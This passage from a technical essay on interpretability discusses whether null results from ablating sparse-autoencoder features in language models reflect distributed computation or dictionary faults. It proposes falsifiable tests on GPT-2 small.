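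That doesn't follow from the neuron result alone. Suppose 40 neurons each add 0.1 to the logit difference for a fact, giving a total of 4. The neurons might all write along one direction, or in groups of five along eight perpendicular directions that later layers read separately. An SAE might represent one direction with one feature or with several:

| How the model and the SAE represent the fact | After removing one neuron | After removing one SAE feature | After projecting out one direction |
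|---|---|---|---|
| One direction, one feature | 3.9 | 0 | 0 |
| One direction, split among eight features | 3.9 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Eight directions, one feature for each | 3.9 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Removing one neuron gives 3.9 in every row. The last row is the only one where removing an SAE feature does so little because the computation is distributed. In the middle row, later layers use a single variable that the dictionary has split up.

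Each row has some evidence behind it. The subject-verb agreement circuits of Marks and colleagues resemble the top row, because removing a few SAE nodes eliminated the behaviour, while eliminating it by removing neurons took hundreds or thousands of them. Cho and colleagues' TopK results fit the middle row, because each ablation had a weaker effect when more features could be active. Facts may belong in the bottom row, because Shone and Dunlap describe several interpretable paths to the same fact. Li and Subramani found that circuits of neurons and circuits of SAE features were about equally necessary, which also suggests that the choice of unit does not explain everything.

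Distributed computation is therefore a good explanation for some null results, probably including many about facts, but it does not rule out faults in the SAE as the cause of others. Shone and Dunlap also counted how many neurons it takes to produce a wrong answer, but that number depends on the original margin. Measuring how much each neuron lowers the logit difference would show whether a few neurons account for most of the drop.

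Each of the competing views makes predictions that could turn out wrong:

| View | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|
| The dictionary is to blame for null results | SAEs of different families and sparsities all give the same small effect, and so does projecting out a direction found without an SAE |
| SAE features are the model's units | Partly random dictionaries do as well when researchers ablate one feature at a time, or stable features have no larger effects than unstable ones |
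| Neurons are the model's units | A few features have an effect that takes thousands of neurons to match, even when the edits are equally large |
| The computation is distributed, whatever the unit | Removing one direction breaks the output and leaves unrelated outputs alone |

Researchers could run most of these tests on Munigety's task. GPT-2 small has at least two public families of SAEs, one with ReLU and one with TopK. For prompts where the answer is "Mary", they would rank the features in each dictionary by gradient times activation, ablate the top ones at every token where they are active, and compare the resulting losses. They would then project out the difference between the average activations on "Mary" prompts and on prompts with other answers, estimated separately at each position in the sentence. If only this projection made the model fail, the dictionaries would be the likely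 reason for the earlier null results. If the projection also had no effect, the information would have to be coming from somewhere else, or the later layers would have to be compensating for its loss.
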